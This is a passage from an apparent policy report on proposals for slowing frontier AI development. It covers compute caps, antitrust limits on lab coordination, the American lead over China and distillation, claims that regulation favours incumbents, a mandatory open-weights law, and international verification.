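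Another AI Futures Project proposal would require labs to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The leader would keep its advantage if it had the most chips. A follower with few customers might have to leave chips idle to comply. That could easily happen to a developer that releases its models openly, because other companies can host them and take the customers.

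OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. No lab could train a model that predicted text better than the limit allowed until researchers had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity is hard to compare between labs and leaves out advances made after pretraining. Larsen and his co-authors add that labs could game the measure. They would welcome the limit but prefer other limits.

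A fixed ceiling would stop the leader first and let followers, including open ones, catch up until they reached it too. When the ceiling rose, the labs could be closer together than before, and the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut safety when labs are close.

### Permission to coordinate

Labs might agree on limits without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. An agreement to delay better models could break that law even if its purpose was safety. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

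The government could permit such an agreement or impose the limit itself. Permission would be quicker, and the leader could slow down without losing its place to the other members. Close followers would be safe from a sudden advance by the leader but might have to give up their chance to overtake it. An open developer outside the agreement could keep going and spoil it. If the members also set the safety standards, they could write ones that only closed models could meet.

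Letting labs coordinate a slowdown could also hurt customers. Executives who meet to discuss training schedules could discuss prices too, and an agreement on when to release models would remove some of the competition that keeps prices down. A narrow permission could let labs coordinate on training and testing but not on prices, customers or contract terms, and could require an official to attend their meetings. If Congress set the limit by law, the labs would not need to agree with one another.

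None of the four measures in the White House accord limits how fast its signatories develop AI. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

### Keeping a lead over China

A longer lead over China would give American labs more time if they slowed down together. In July, Amodei called for measures on chips and distillation that would help to lengthen the lead, and he also wants better protection against theft of models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as three bills that Amodei backs. Anthropic argues that America is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its advantage in computing power.

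ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a calculation by the think tank IFP that leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap, leaving the Chinese labs six to seven months behind. Blocking distillation completely would therefore roughly double the lead American labs could use to slow down. ChinaTalk says Chinese labs also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper with time.

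The labs have made distillation harder, but they probably can't stop it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences, which include hiding the model's reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But distillers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes on a customer's computer, and they can test which code works. Coding, the skill most useful for automating AI research, may therefore be the hardest to protect.

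These measures help the leader and its close American followers, which still compete with each other but have more time before a Chinese lab catches up. Chinese developers of open models lose the most. Their customers lose too, because the models that limit American labs' prices and stay available under an American access order would arrive later or be worse. American companies that publish some of their models' weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, might gain from fewer Chinese competitors, unless Congress wrote the distillation rules so broadly that they also stopped lawful uses.

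### The charge of protecting incumbents

In July, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, and the accusation resurfaced after each of Amodei's essays. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in November that regulating labs with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut out everyone else. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, expects this even if Amodei is sincere, because only the frontier labs understand the technical details well enough to draft the rules. Gold also expects each new incident to add a requirement that large companies could afford more easily than small ones.

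Fixed testing costs are a serious problem for smaller labs. If tests and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

A law can spare smaller developers by exempting those below a threshold. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that adapts an existing model is unlikely to meet either condition.

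But an exemption can also cover developers close to the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the computing power in California's threshold, and the model still came close to GPT-5. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover such a developer, although the developer would have to pay for some testing to find out whether it was exempt. Either kind of threshold would exempt small start-ups, but a capability threshold would apply to efficient companies trying to catch the leader, and the argument that rivals restrain the leader depends on those companies.

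Amodei's proposals don't entirely look like those of a company seeking protection. An incumbent would usually want a single federal standard that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei opposing both, arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Still, a rule that costs Anthropic money can protect it from challengers if it costs them more. Having evaluators chosen and paid independently of the labs would reduce that risk, as would giving smaller developers a say in how the tests work.

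### Publishing every model

Gold proposes a different law, which would require any model that a company offers to the public to have open weights. Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model, and OpenAI would have to do the same for Astra. Gold thinks the law would slow progress at the frontier, substantially hurt the leaders, and give them "nothing in it to game or dodge".

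The mechanism is probably financial. If anyone could host Fable, competition would push its price towards the cost of running it, and Anthropic would struggle to recover what it had spent on training. It would then have less reason to pay for a larger model. Close followers would catch up with every release, open developers would no longer be at a disadvantage, and customers would not have to depend on one supplier for a model already on sale.

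However, the law would not cover internal models. A lab could keep its best system, use it to write software or design drugs, and sell those products instead of access to the model. Competitors and customers would then be further from the true frontier, and the lab would have more private power than before. Foreign labs would get every published American model free. Attackers would get the models too, without filters, and defenders would not have the head start that Anthropic gave Glasswing's partners. The law could work better if it covered only models that had passed a test for dangerous capabilities, but that would bring back the regulators Gold wants to avoid.

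### Developers outside the rules

Congress can bind American labs, but it can't make Moonshot or Z.ai test a model or wait 90 days. It could forbid American cloud companies from hosting untested models, which would reduce American businesses' use of them, but it could not remove a published model from computers abroad or easily stop someone from downloading a copy.

Chinese labs might also slow down if American labs did, because they learn so much from the leaders. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. ChinaTalk argues that holding finished models back for longer would barely reduce the true lead, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk also expects that limits on computing power would shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

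American labs may be able to give up half of their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead, assuming that a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose six and a half months, roughly their whole present lead if Chinese labs continued to gain as much from distillation. A lab can therefore slow down considerably before Chinese rivals overtake it, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants.

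The AI Futures Project thinks that American rules could provide at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. Lifland wants American labs to pause research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

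Some groups have begun to describe what an agreement would contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and dangerous research but keep existing safe AI available. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing AI talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

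Verification would be harder between countries than within one. An evaluator at an American lab can read its code and question its staff, who risk prosecution if they lie. A government checking its rival would need stronger evidence, such as data from devices that monitor the connections between chips, and would still have to find any undeclared data centres.
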